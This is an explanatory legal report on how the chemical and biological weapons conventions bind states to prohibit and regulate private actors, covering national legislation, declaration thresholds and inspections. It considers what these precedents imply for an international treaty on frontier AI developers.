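# Treaty duties on states to prohibit and regulate private actors: chemical, biological and nuclear precedents and their use for AI developers

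## How a treaty between states reaches companies and individuals

Several arms control treaties oblige the states that join them to control private conduct. A state that has joined, known as a state party, must forbid the people and companies under its authority to do certain things, such as making a nerve agent. Some of the treaties also oblige it to supervise the industries that handle the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most detailed rules of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the United Nations Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 and a group of nuclear security conventions contain others. The people and firms on the receiving end are private actors, meaning persons, companies or groups that are not organs of a state. (Resolution 1540 uses "non-state actor", a term with a narrower legal definition.)

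A treaty is an agreement between governments, so its rules reach a chemical plant only through national law. If that law has a gap at any step, the state is still bound by the treaty, but the plant has no legal duty to follow its rules. Any treaty on artificial intelligence would face the same problem, because companies build most of the leading systems.

### One rule, from The Hague to the factory floor

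Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (human beings, and bodies such as companies) from doing what the state itself may not do, and to pass criminal legislation to that effect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, attaches great importance to these national measures because its verification system covers private chemical enterprises as well as government sites.

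A legislature then turns the state's treaty duty into a law that binds companies and individuals. The UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* replaces "each State Party undertakes" with "no person shall", and anyone who uses, makes, possesses or helps to transfer a chemical weapon faces up to life in prison. The definition covers any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals, unless the person intends it only for permitted purposes. A tanker of chlorine is therefore lawful if its owner intends it only for industrial use. A court deciding what the person intended must consider the types and quantities of chemicals involved.

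An agency then applies the statute day to day. Every party to the Convention must name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other parties. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and collects information from about 350 organisations, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). How much it requires of them depends on the chemical. The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, with the tightest controls on Schedule 1, which includes nerve and blister agents. Eleven organisations received licences in 2025 to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and only two of those could produce them. Most of the others only have to report. Sixty-six organisations filed returns on large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals,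 and 253 reported smaller dealings in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the government passes on as national totals.

International inspectors check a sample of these returns. The OPCW carried out five routine inspections in Britain in 2025, three at industrial sites producing unscheduled organic chemicals and two at the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The 1996 Act gives inspectors the right to enter private sites and creates offences connected with inspections.

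States prosecute individuals who break the ban. In 2015 a London court jailed Mohammed Ali, of Liverpool, for eight years for attempting to possess a chemical weapon. BBC News, in *Breaking Bad fan jailed over Dark Web ricin plot*, reported that he had arranged to buy 500 mg of the poison ricin online from an FBI agent posing as a supplier, who sent him harmless powder. A year earlier a jury had convicted Kuntal Patel of acquiring abrin, a similar plant toxin. She was charged under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, according to Mr Justice Singh's sentencing remarks in *R v Kuntal Patel* (2014). Toxins fall under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so prosecutors could choose between two statutes.

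Finally, the Convention requires each state to send annual declarations to the OPCW. The OPCW's checklist for lawmakers, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, tells states to require people and companies to report to the National Authority whatever the state must declare. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, within the 90-day limit, and its forecast of Schedule 1 activity for 2026 on 20 August 2025. Two months later the OPCW's secretariat sent member states *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025), a note on which states had filed such forecasts.

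Few countries need a system as large as Britain's. The OPCW accepts that a state with little chemical industry may have a National Authority of one or two people inside a ministry, and that the legal steps a state must take "may be very few or quite extensive".

### Why the treaty does not bind the firm itself

Governments negotiate treaties, consent to them and answer to one another for breaches. They have mostly kept the power to decide what their own residents may do, and most treaty bodies have no police or criminal courts to take over that role. Exceptions include international courts, which try individuals for genocide and war crimes, and investment treaties, which give companies rights they can enforce against governments. Arms control treaties still largely leave each government to regulate its own residents and companies.

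A country's constitution determines whether a treaty also counts as law inside that country. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's legal duties until Parliament legislates, an approach lawyers call dualist. The Dutch constitution is closer to the opposite approach, called monist. Treaty provisions suited to binding individuals bind them once the government has published the provisions. The biological and chemical weapons conventions allow for both approaches. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), requires each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same phrase.

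The United States falls between the two. Some treaties, called "self-executing", take effect in its courts directly, while others require legislation from Congress. The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States breached a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation, but held that neither the judgment nor the president's memorandum was binding domestic law, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Yet the executive branch has primary responsibility for entering into international agreements (Mulligan 2023, *International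 Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). A president can therefore commit the country to controls on private firms but lack the authority to impose them, beyond whatever powers existing statutes provide.

A criminal ban needs a statute nearly everywhere, including in monist countries. Courts do not punish people without a law that defines the offence and sets a penalty, and the weapons treaties leave both to the states parties. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of illustrative clauses for drafters, leaves blanks in each offence for the level of intent, the length of imprisonment and the fine. India's statute gives listed articles of the Convention the force of law and reprints them in a schedule titled *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. The first of these articles begins "Each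 State Party". A court could not punish an individual under that wording alone, so a statute of this type also needs clauses that address persons and set penalties.

Once a treaty rule is enacted in a national statute, national judges decide how far it goes. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, went to the home of her husband's lover at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and door knob. The only injury was a burned thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act by which Congress had implemented the Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It described the Convention as "not self-executing", so only the statute could apply to Bond. The Act followed the treaty's wording closely, but the Court read it narrowly because it was unwilling to conclude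 that Congress had meant to take over the punishment of local assaults, normally a matter for the individual states. It expressly declined to interpret the Convention itself. The case is weak evidence of a gap in American law on chemical weapons, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault. But it shows that two countries can enact nearly the same words and end up with bans that cover different conduct.

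### What the state owes, and where

International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome. One example is the duty to enact criminal legislation against chemical weapons, and an outsider can check whether a state has met it by reading the state's statutes. An obligation of conduct requires adequate effort, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs. Lawyers judge that effort by a standard of care called due diligence.

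Deep-sea mining is the clearest example of the second sort. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the law of the sea gives that state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) examined that phrase in its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. As a commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains, the tribunal's seabed chamber treated the responsibility as an obligation of conduct, so the state does not have to guarantee that the company complies in every case. A state with sound rules and serious enforcement has met its obligation even if the company breaks those rules.

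The Chemical Weapons Convention contains both sorts of duty. One is the duty to legislate. The other is in Article VI, which *National Implementation Measures* summarises as a duty to adopt the measures necessary to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. The guide is published by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws. On the seabed chamber's reasoning, Article VI probably does not make a government answerable for every poisoner, but a government would be answerable if it had never set up a system for monitoring the chemicals.

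A state's authority over private actors rests mainly on territorial jurisdiction, which covers everyone inside its borders, and nationality jurisdiction, which covers its nationals wherever they are. The Convention calls for both, but its nationality rule, as quoted in a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief on the local bill, applies to "natural persons", which leaves out companies. The OPCW kit's sample clause on acts abroad has the same limit. A country that enacted only the treaty's minimum could prosecute an engineer for work at a foreign plant, but not the company that sent her. The UK Parliament went further and applied its ban to British-incorporated companies acting anywhere in the world.

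### Lawful industry and people seeking weapons

These laws deal with two very different groups. The first is lawful industry, which includes firms, universities and laboratories. They have known addresses and a strong interest in keeping their permits, so a government can reach them with licences, forms and visits. The second is people who want a weapon, from lone buyers such as Ali to the Japanese extremists who carried out two sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995. They will not declare what they hold, so the state has to rely on criminal law and police work. Britain's National Authority deals with hundreds of organisations every year, whereas the US Supreme Court counted only a handful of prosecutions in the first sixteen years of the American ban. Industry also holds materials that the second group wants. Bond, for example, stole one of her two chemicals from her employer, a chemical manufacturer.

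### The question for AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly belong to the first population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Industry alone produced 87 of them and academia one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. These figures are a rough guide, because the dataset is hand-picked and "notable" is a broader class than "frontier", but they leave little doubt that companies build most frontier models. If governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, or to require tests before release, the agreement would bind the United States and China, which would then have to bind OpenAI and Alibaba through their own laws.

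Each step by which the chemical weapons treaty reaches companies would have a counterpart in an AI treaty, but some look harder to put in place. A government can declare only what it knows, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models or of the training data. A declaration system would therefore need a law requiring companies to give the state this information. Jurisdiction is also difficult, because a company incorporated in one country can train a model in a data centre in another. A rule based on nationality would not cover that company's work abroad if it applied only to human beings.

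The question is whether experience with chemicals, pathogens and nuclear material supports treaty duties on states to control AI developers, and if so, which duties. Several kinds of evidence bear on it. Treaty texts show what states promised, but not whether they kept the promise. The OPCW (2025) reports every year on how far its members have carried out Article VII, most recently for the twelve months to July 2025. Such official counts can test whether states have passed laws and submitted reports, but they include laws that nobody enforces. Independent scores and statistical studies can be used to check governments' own accounts and to test which sorts of country legislate. Case histories show how the law worked against an actual plot, smuggling network or careless firm, but there are few of them and they over-represent failures. Court decisions establish when a state must answer for a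 private actor it failed to control. AI laws already in force show what governments can make developers do. Draft AI treaties bind nobody, and are useful mainly for testing whether the chemical and nuclear designs can be written down for AI.

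## The Chemical Weapons Convention: criminal law, declarations and inspections of industry

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers national criminal law, and Article VI covers lawful industry. The two articles fill four pages in the OPCW's English text of the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Verification Annex, which contains the thresholds, deadlines and rules for inspectors, fills almost a hundred.

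### What Articles VI and VII require

Article VII(1)(a) requires a state's criminal ban on private conduct within its jurisdiction to cover "any activity prohibited to a State Party", which includes everything Article I prohibits. Article I bars states from helping, encouraging or inducing anyone to make a chemical weapon, so national law must also cover the broker who finds a supplier and the engineer who designs the plant, even if neither handles a toxic chemical.

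Article VII(1)(b) forbids a state to permit prohibited activity in any place under its control, which would include land that its army occupies abroad. This clause does not mention legislation, so a state could comply by sending soldiers to shut down a workshop. The nationality rule in Article VII(1)(c) covers individuals abroad but not companies. Much of the evidence in such a case will be in another country, and Article VII(2) obliges the parties to give each other legal assistance.

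Article VII(4), on the National Authority, and Article VII(5) impose duties on states, not directly on private persons. Article VII(5) requires each state party to tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 states parties had reported implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

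Article VI(2) requires each state to restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes. This duty covers every toxic chemical, listed or not, and the state chooses the measures. The same paragraph requires the state to open the listed chemicals, and the plants that handle them, to international verification. Companies must therefore file annual forms and, above a certain size, admit inspectors.

### A weapon defined by purpose

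Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a closed list, applying the same test as the British Act to toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them). Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. It allows peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. Governments can differ on the details when they copy these permitted purposes into national law. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that regulates firms under the treaty, counts capital punishment as a law enforcement purpose in its *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*.

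This kind of definition covers chemicals not yet invented and still allows ordinary industrial uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

A criminal ban that depends on purpose is hard to enforce by itself, because the same chemical can be a factory's raw material or a weapon, and the only difference may be what its owner plans to do with it. Police usually learn of such plans from a tip-off, an undercover sale or an attack. Industry controls rely on things an outsider can measure, such as how much a plant makes, where the product goes and whether the equipment fits the declared process. If a plant makes ten times what its customers buy, its managers have to explain the surplus, even if nobody can prove intent.

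The controls also depend on the ban, because they apply mostly to listed chemicals. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules and is not an organic compound, so the owner of a chlorine plant does not have to declare its output under the Verification Annex. But a person who releases chlorine to kill people has used a chemical weapon. The lists also lag behind the development of new agents. In 2019 the states parties agreed to add the nerve agents known as Novichoks to Schedule 1. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, and many governments have been slow to add it to national law. A properly drafted ban, however, already covered anyone who made a Novichok as a weapon before the change.

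The criterion is so broad that a statute copying it can cover poisonings that have nothing to do with arms control, a problem the US Supreme Court addressed in *Bond v. United States*.

### The schedules and their thresholds

The schedules sort chemicals roughly by how much commercial use they have, as BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* explains. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no industrial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some use, in products such as inks, flame retardants and insecticides. Manufacturers make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for plastics, pesticides, batteries and toiletries.

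The Convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of organic chemicals, such as acetone, that are on none of its lists. These plants matter because some could switch to making something more dangerous. The declaration threshold is lower for products containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that occur in nerve and mustard agents.

The table gives the annual thresholds in Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex.

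| Class | Example | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Notice to the state; maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | Production | 100 g; any amount at the state's main small-scale facility or its facility for protective research | Every declared facility | Length fixed in an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, BZ | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours; 96 hours |
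| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, PFIB | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Other facilities | Acetone | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes of all such chemicals at a site | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |
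| Other facilities, product with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |

The "activity" column affects whether customers must make declarations. A factory that buys more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year and turns it into something else must declare it, as the maker must, but a factory that buys phosgene does not have to declare what it consumes. Several proposals for AI would set a similar trigger based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

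### Two plants: thiodiglycol and phosgene

Suppose a British plant makes 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026 and expects to make the same amount in 2027. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, and also a direct precursor of mustard gas. The plant's output is above both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

The firm must file two reports with the National Authority, each before the government's own deadline. The government must send the OPCW a forecast for 2027 by early November 2026 and a report on 2026 by the end of March 2027. Part VII of the Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, lists what the reports must contain. The firm gives its name and address, the building, the plant's main activities and its production capacity.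 It also gives the tonnage it made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and the purpose, including the types of product and the countries it exported to. If the firm decides in mid-2027 to make an extra batch, the government must declare it at least five days before production starts. If the plant closed, the firm would still have to file reports for a time, because the threshold covers the previous three calendar years.

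Inspectors may visit the plant, and the first visit should take place within a year of the first declaration. They choose the date so that the firm cannot predict it, and the government gets at least 48 hours' notice. They can spend up to 96 hours on site. They follow the material from the delivery area through the feed lines and reaction vessels to storage and waste, compare the records with the declaration, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. In particular, they check whether the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemical, whether its output matches the declaration, and whether any thiodiglycol has gone missing. On the first visit they also assess how much risk the plant poses, which affects how often they return. No site receives more than two routine Schedule 2 inspections a year.

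Suppose a second plant makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year and expects no change. It is over the 30-tonne declaration threshold, and the deadlines for the government are the same. The UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) requires a forecast from every site that will exceed 30 tonnes in the coming year. But the firm reports much less. Under Part VIII of the Annex, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it names the site, its owner, its main activities and the chemical, states the purpose, and ticks a range, here "30 to 200 tonnes".

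The phosgene does not make the site subject to routine inspection, because 150 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold. Inspectors could visit if the firm forecast more than 200 tonnes, or if a second plant on the site also made 150 tonnes, since the threshold applies to the combined output of all declared plants there. They could also visit if the site made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals. Any state party that suspected a breach could request a challenge inspection under Article IX, regardless of these thresholds.

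The inspection thresholds reflect the volume of trade more than the danger of each chemical. A precursor is subject to four-day inspections at 25 tonnes, while phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, is subject to none at 150. Industry uses so much phosgene that a threshold of ten tonnes would have overwhelmed the inspectors with plants doing nothing unusual. The drafters accepted this gap to keep the number of inspections manageable. For a plant in that gap, the treaty relies on the plant's declaration, the criminal law and whatever the national government chooses to check.

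### From the firm to The Hague: the British figures

According to an earlier edition of the UK National Authority's guidance, a British firm enters its figures in an online database by a deadline that the Authority sets in a legal notice. The Authority compiles the national declaration and sends it to the OPCW through a secure electronic system. The OPCW's secretariat then decides which sites to visit.

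In 2025 one organisation declared Schedule 1 activity, nine declared Schedule 2 activity above the thresholds and none declared Schedule 3 production, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The phosgene plant in the example would have been the only Schedule 3 producer on the British list. In 1998, 14 organisations declared Schedule 3 production and 153 declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals, compared with 66 in 2025. Britain sets no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so it also collects data on individual sites below the thresholds, which it does not have to pass on.

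The OPCW carried out 227 inspections in Britain from 1997 to 2025. Of these, 149 were at sites that handled Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals or made ordinary organic chemicals, and most of the rest concerned old weapons and former weapons plants. Inspectors took samples for analysis at one organic chemical site in 2025. The department reports that all five visits that year ended without unresolved issues, although this is the inspected government's own account.

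These figures also give a rough idea of how often the OPCW inspects firms. Over the ten years to 2025, organisations filed 773 annual declarations for ordinary organic chemicals and the OPCW made 40 inspections, or about one for every 19 declarations. For Schedule 2 chemicals, there were 105 declarations and 11 inspections, or about one for every ten. The pandemic lowered both rates, and some of the declared sites were too small to inspect.

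The treaty keeps the inspection rate low for large industries. Part IX of the Annex, *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, caps the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 and other production sites. For a country with N declared sites of these types, the cap is 3 + 0.05N or 20, whichever is lower. Britain received six inspections in 2024, which was its cap if each British organisation had one site. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 can expect inspections at no more than 2% of them in a year. Inspections on that scale can deter a firm from filing false returns, but routine supervision of most plants falls to national governments.

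### Approval for Schedule 1 facilities

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are the part of the regime closest to licensing, where an activity is forbidden unless a government approves it first. Part VI of the Annex (*Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It also bars a country as a whole from holding more than one tonne at any time or acquiring more than one tonne in a year.

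Most production must be at a single small-scale facility that the state has approved, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres. The state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. It may also approve others to make between 100 g and 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories making less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes need not declare anything to the OPCW, and its inspectors do not visit them. Their stocks still count towards the national ceiling, so a government needs some way of knowing about them.

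Britain deals with this by licensing anyone who produces, possesses or uses a Schedule 1 chemical, with some exemptions, such as to support medical research. It therefore has more licence holders than Schedule 1 organisations to declare. Licence holders must report each year what they have made and used.

In the United States, a company that plans a new production facility to make more than 100 g a year for research or medicine must send BIS a declaration with a detailed technical description at least 200 days before it starts. If BIS does not respond within 30 days, the facility counts as approved. This tacit approval can meet the treaty's requirement of state approval, as can the explicit approval that a British laboratory needs.

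### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors who can follow a process from raw material to finished product could learn details of a plant that would help its competitors. Article VI(10) therefore requires the OPCW's secretariat to avoid "undue intrusion" into lawful chemical activity, and Article VIII(5) limits it to the information it needs. A separate annex governs confidential data.

Other governments can ask for the list of declared sites, but it omits some of what firms have reported. For a Schedule 2 plant, they can learn the owner, address, main activities and name of the chemical. The secretariat does not have to pass on the tonnage, production capacity or exact building. A rival company that obtained the list would therefore learn that the thiodiglycol plant exists, but not how much it sells.

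Much of the protection during a visit is physical. BIS advises American firms to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, black out unrelated passages in records and plan a route that avoids certain areas. The number of inspectors who enter a room may also be limited. The firm has to identify its secrets beforehand, because officials will treat information as confidential only if told that it is. A US government team escorts the inspectors throughout, and its leader decides whether a request for access is reasonable. The inspectors give no pass or fail grade, but they leave written preliminary findings, which the firm can help to correct before both team leaders sign them.

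These limits restrict what inspectors can learn, but inspectors can still check the firm's claims. In routine inspections, they compare the declared process with records and samples. At Schedule 3 and other production sites, their main technical task is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, which they can do without learning the recipe for the product.

### How the United States applies the treaty to firms

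The United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, and President Bill Clinton delegated the power to make rules for industry to the Commerce Department in June 1999. *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999), a rule issued by the department and dated 30 December 1999, set out what firms had to report. For more than two and a half years, the country had a treaty duty to declare its industry's activities but no reporting rules in force for companies. Britain had passed its Act in 1996, and 132 organisations there declared ordinary organic chemical production in 1997.

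The regulations apply to every person and facility in the United States except those of the Defense and Energy Departments and other government agencies that opt out. The State Department is the National Authority, while the Commerce Department, through BIS, collects the declarations and escorts inspectors at private sites. The regulations draw on the 1998 Act and, for limits on importing scheduled chemicals, on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign commerce during a declared emergency.

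The US Constitution restricts searches of business premises, so BIS asks the owner or manager of a private factory for consent before taking foreign inspectors inside. According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the firm has four hours to agree after it receives the inspection notice. If it does not agree, BIS goes to court for an administrative warrant. A firm that has signed an agreement with the OPCW about how inspections will run can still refuse consent.

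BIS's *Enforcement* lists the penalties, with these amounts in the April 2026 text:

- up to $25,000 for wilfully refusing or obstructing an inspection that the Act authorises, with each day counting as a new violation;
- up to $5,000 for wilfully failing to keep records or file a report;
- up to a year in prison, a fine or both for doing any of these things knowingly;
- up to ten years in prison for an individual who wilfully breaks the import limits on Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals;
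- any term of years in prison for making or using a chemical weapon, and life imprisonment or death if someone dies.

Since a firm may lawfully withhold consent, the penalty for refusing entry probably matters most after a court has issued a warrant. Enforcing the civil penalties is slow and formal. BIS investigates and recommends a charge, the State Department issues it, and the company has 15 business days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The State Department's rules, in the eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, confirm that the two departments share this work.

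A $5,000 fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, so the fine alone is unlikely to explain why such firms file declarations. The risk of a criminal record for a manager, or of a public dispute over chemical weapons, is probably a stronger reason.

### Why the chemical industry supported the regime

Chemical companies helped shape these rules. During the 1980s, trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the treaty's negotiators in Geneva on what inspectors could check in civilian plants without halting production or revealing confidential processes. The Australian government brought officials and company representatives together in Canberra in 1989. Several governments also tested draft inspection procedures at working factories.

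Reputation was one motive. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and it had bought precursors and equipment from Western firms. Companies wanted a way to show that they were not part of that trade. They also had reason to expect tighter controls in any case, and a single set of international rules was easier to work under than different export restrictions in each country.

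The final text has many provisions that chemical firms would have wanted. Article VI(1) affirms a right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and under Article VI(11) the rules must not hamper economic or technological development. The caps on inspections, the broad production ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals and the limits on what other governments may see reduce the burden on firms.

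The Convention's trade restrictions gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. From April 2000, states parties could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, so a manufacturer in a country outside the Convention risked losing foreign customers. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association made this argument when it urged the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

The Convention also required firms to give up almost none of their products, because Schedule 1 chemicals have very little industrial use. A treaty that limited the size of AI models would restrict the regulated companies' main product, so their support would be much harder to win.

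## Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention: a duty to "prohibit and prevent" with no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with private actors in a single sentence, Article IV, which obliges each state party to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The duty covers private laboratories and companies as well as government ones. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for a network of non-governmental groups, explains in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) that the parties are states rather than governments, so the rules apply to all activity inside a state, whoever runs it.

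The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out thresholds, forms and deadlines for similar duties. Article IV has none of these, so a government has to work out its obligations from the article's wording and from what the parties have since agreed about it.

### What the wording requires

"Any necessary measures" leaves the choice of measures to each state. In UNODA's view, what is necessary depends on a country's circumstances and legal system. Article IV does not mention criminal law, and governments implemented it at very different speeds. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it ratified the Convention. The United States ratified in 1975 but had no criminal statute written for the purpose until 1990. But the word "necessary" sets a minimum. If a country's law allowed a private person to grow anthrax bacteria as a weapon, its government could hardly argue that a ban was unnecessary.

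"Prohibit" requires a law that forbids and punishes the conduct, so this part of the duty is an obligation of result. "Prevent" adds steps that come before any crime. A criminal ban does not stop a thief from walking out of a laboratory with a vial. To make theft harder, a government has to know which laboratories hold dangerous organisms, make them secure their stocks and check who has access. A ban alone would also not have alerted governments to the past smuggling networks that CBW Events cites, in which companies contributed to weapons programmes without their home governments' knowledge.

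No state can stop every theft or find every secret laboratory, so "prevent" is probably an obligation of conduct. A single attack would not prove that the state had broken the treaty. But a state that had never tried to find out which of its laboratories held anthrax would struggle to show due diligence.

Under the phrase "in accordance with its constitutional processes", a state may choose how to carry out the duty, whether by statute, decree or provincial law. A deadlocked parliament does not excuse a failure to do so, because under the general law of treaties a state cannot rely on its internal law to justify a breach.

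The last phrase sets where the duty applies. "Territory" covers everyone inside the state's borders, including foreign-owned firms. "Jurisdiction" adds places such as ships that fly the state's flag, and "control anywhere" adds military bases and occupied land abroad. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IV does not expressly require a state to punish its nationals for making a weapon in another country.

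The list of activities in Article IV also omits use and transfer. Omitting use matters little in practice, because a person can hardly use a weapon without first acquiring or holding it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that the parties declared in 1996 that use violates the Convention anyway. Omitting transfer is more serious for private trade.

### Transfers to "any recipient whatsoever"

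Article III forbids a state party to transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes armed groups and companies as well as governments. Its ban on assisting or encouraging others to acquire these weapons names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, that ban might not cover a government that taught an armed group to grow a pathogen but handed over no material. The parties have dealt with this by reaffirming at their review conferences that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those inside a country.

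Article III covers only the state's own actions. Suppose a private manufacturer wants to sell a fermenter, a vessel for growing micro-organisms, to a private laboratory abroad. The state is not the seller, and Article IV does not mention transfers. The parties filled this gap with export controls. Their review conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 called for "effective national export controls", so that transfers to any recipient go ahead only if the intended use is lawful. In practice, the manufacturer applies for a licence, and an official asks who the buyer is and what the fermenter is for.

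The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes that language alongside an older, competing understanding that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, because Article X promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Exporting and importing countries have argued for decades over how to balance the two.

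### What review conferences have added, and its legal weight

The parties meet about every five years to review the Convention. One purpose of these conferences is to reach "additional understandings and agreements", according to *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, a UN research institute's guide (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021). The understandings on Article IV are much more specific than the Article itself.

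The main passage, in a United Nations committee paper from the 2011 conference, calls on states to adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation" and, if their constitutions permit, to apply them to their nationals anywhere in the world. The passage covers "natural or legal persons", so it includes companies, which the chemical treaty's nationality rule leaves out. The conferences have also asked states to secure dangerous agents in laboratories and in transit against unauthorized access and removal.

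The legal weight of these statements depends on how the parties phrased them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters of a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The 1996 statement on use fits that rule well, since the parties were saying what the Convention covers. Where the parties used the words "calls upon", they were making a request, and a state that ignored it would not breach the Convention for that reason alone. Other governments could still cite the passage as evidence of which measures the parties regard as necessary.

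The 2006 conference also failed to adopt an Action Plan on National Implementation, which would have given states a common programme of work. BWPP, the network for which Guthrie reports, printed the text among the plans not adopted. Members of the chemical treaty had adopted a similar plan in 2003.

### What the Convention leaves out

Article I of the Convention uses the same general purpose criterion as the chemical treaty and bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. But the Convention has no schedules, so a laboratory manager has no list to check and no threshold at which a duty to report begins. Thresholds by weight would work badly for living things, because a technician can grow a large stock from one vial. AI models raise a similar problem, since anyone who obtains a copy of a model's files can make more copies.

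The Biological Weapons Convention does not require firms to declare anything. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year through confidence-building measures, a set of forms they later expanded to cover vaccine plants and national legislation. These forms are the nearest equivalent to the chemical industry's declarations, but the Convention's text does not require them and many states send none. The Convention also does not require states to report their laws, whereas Article VII(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

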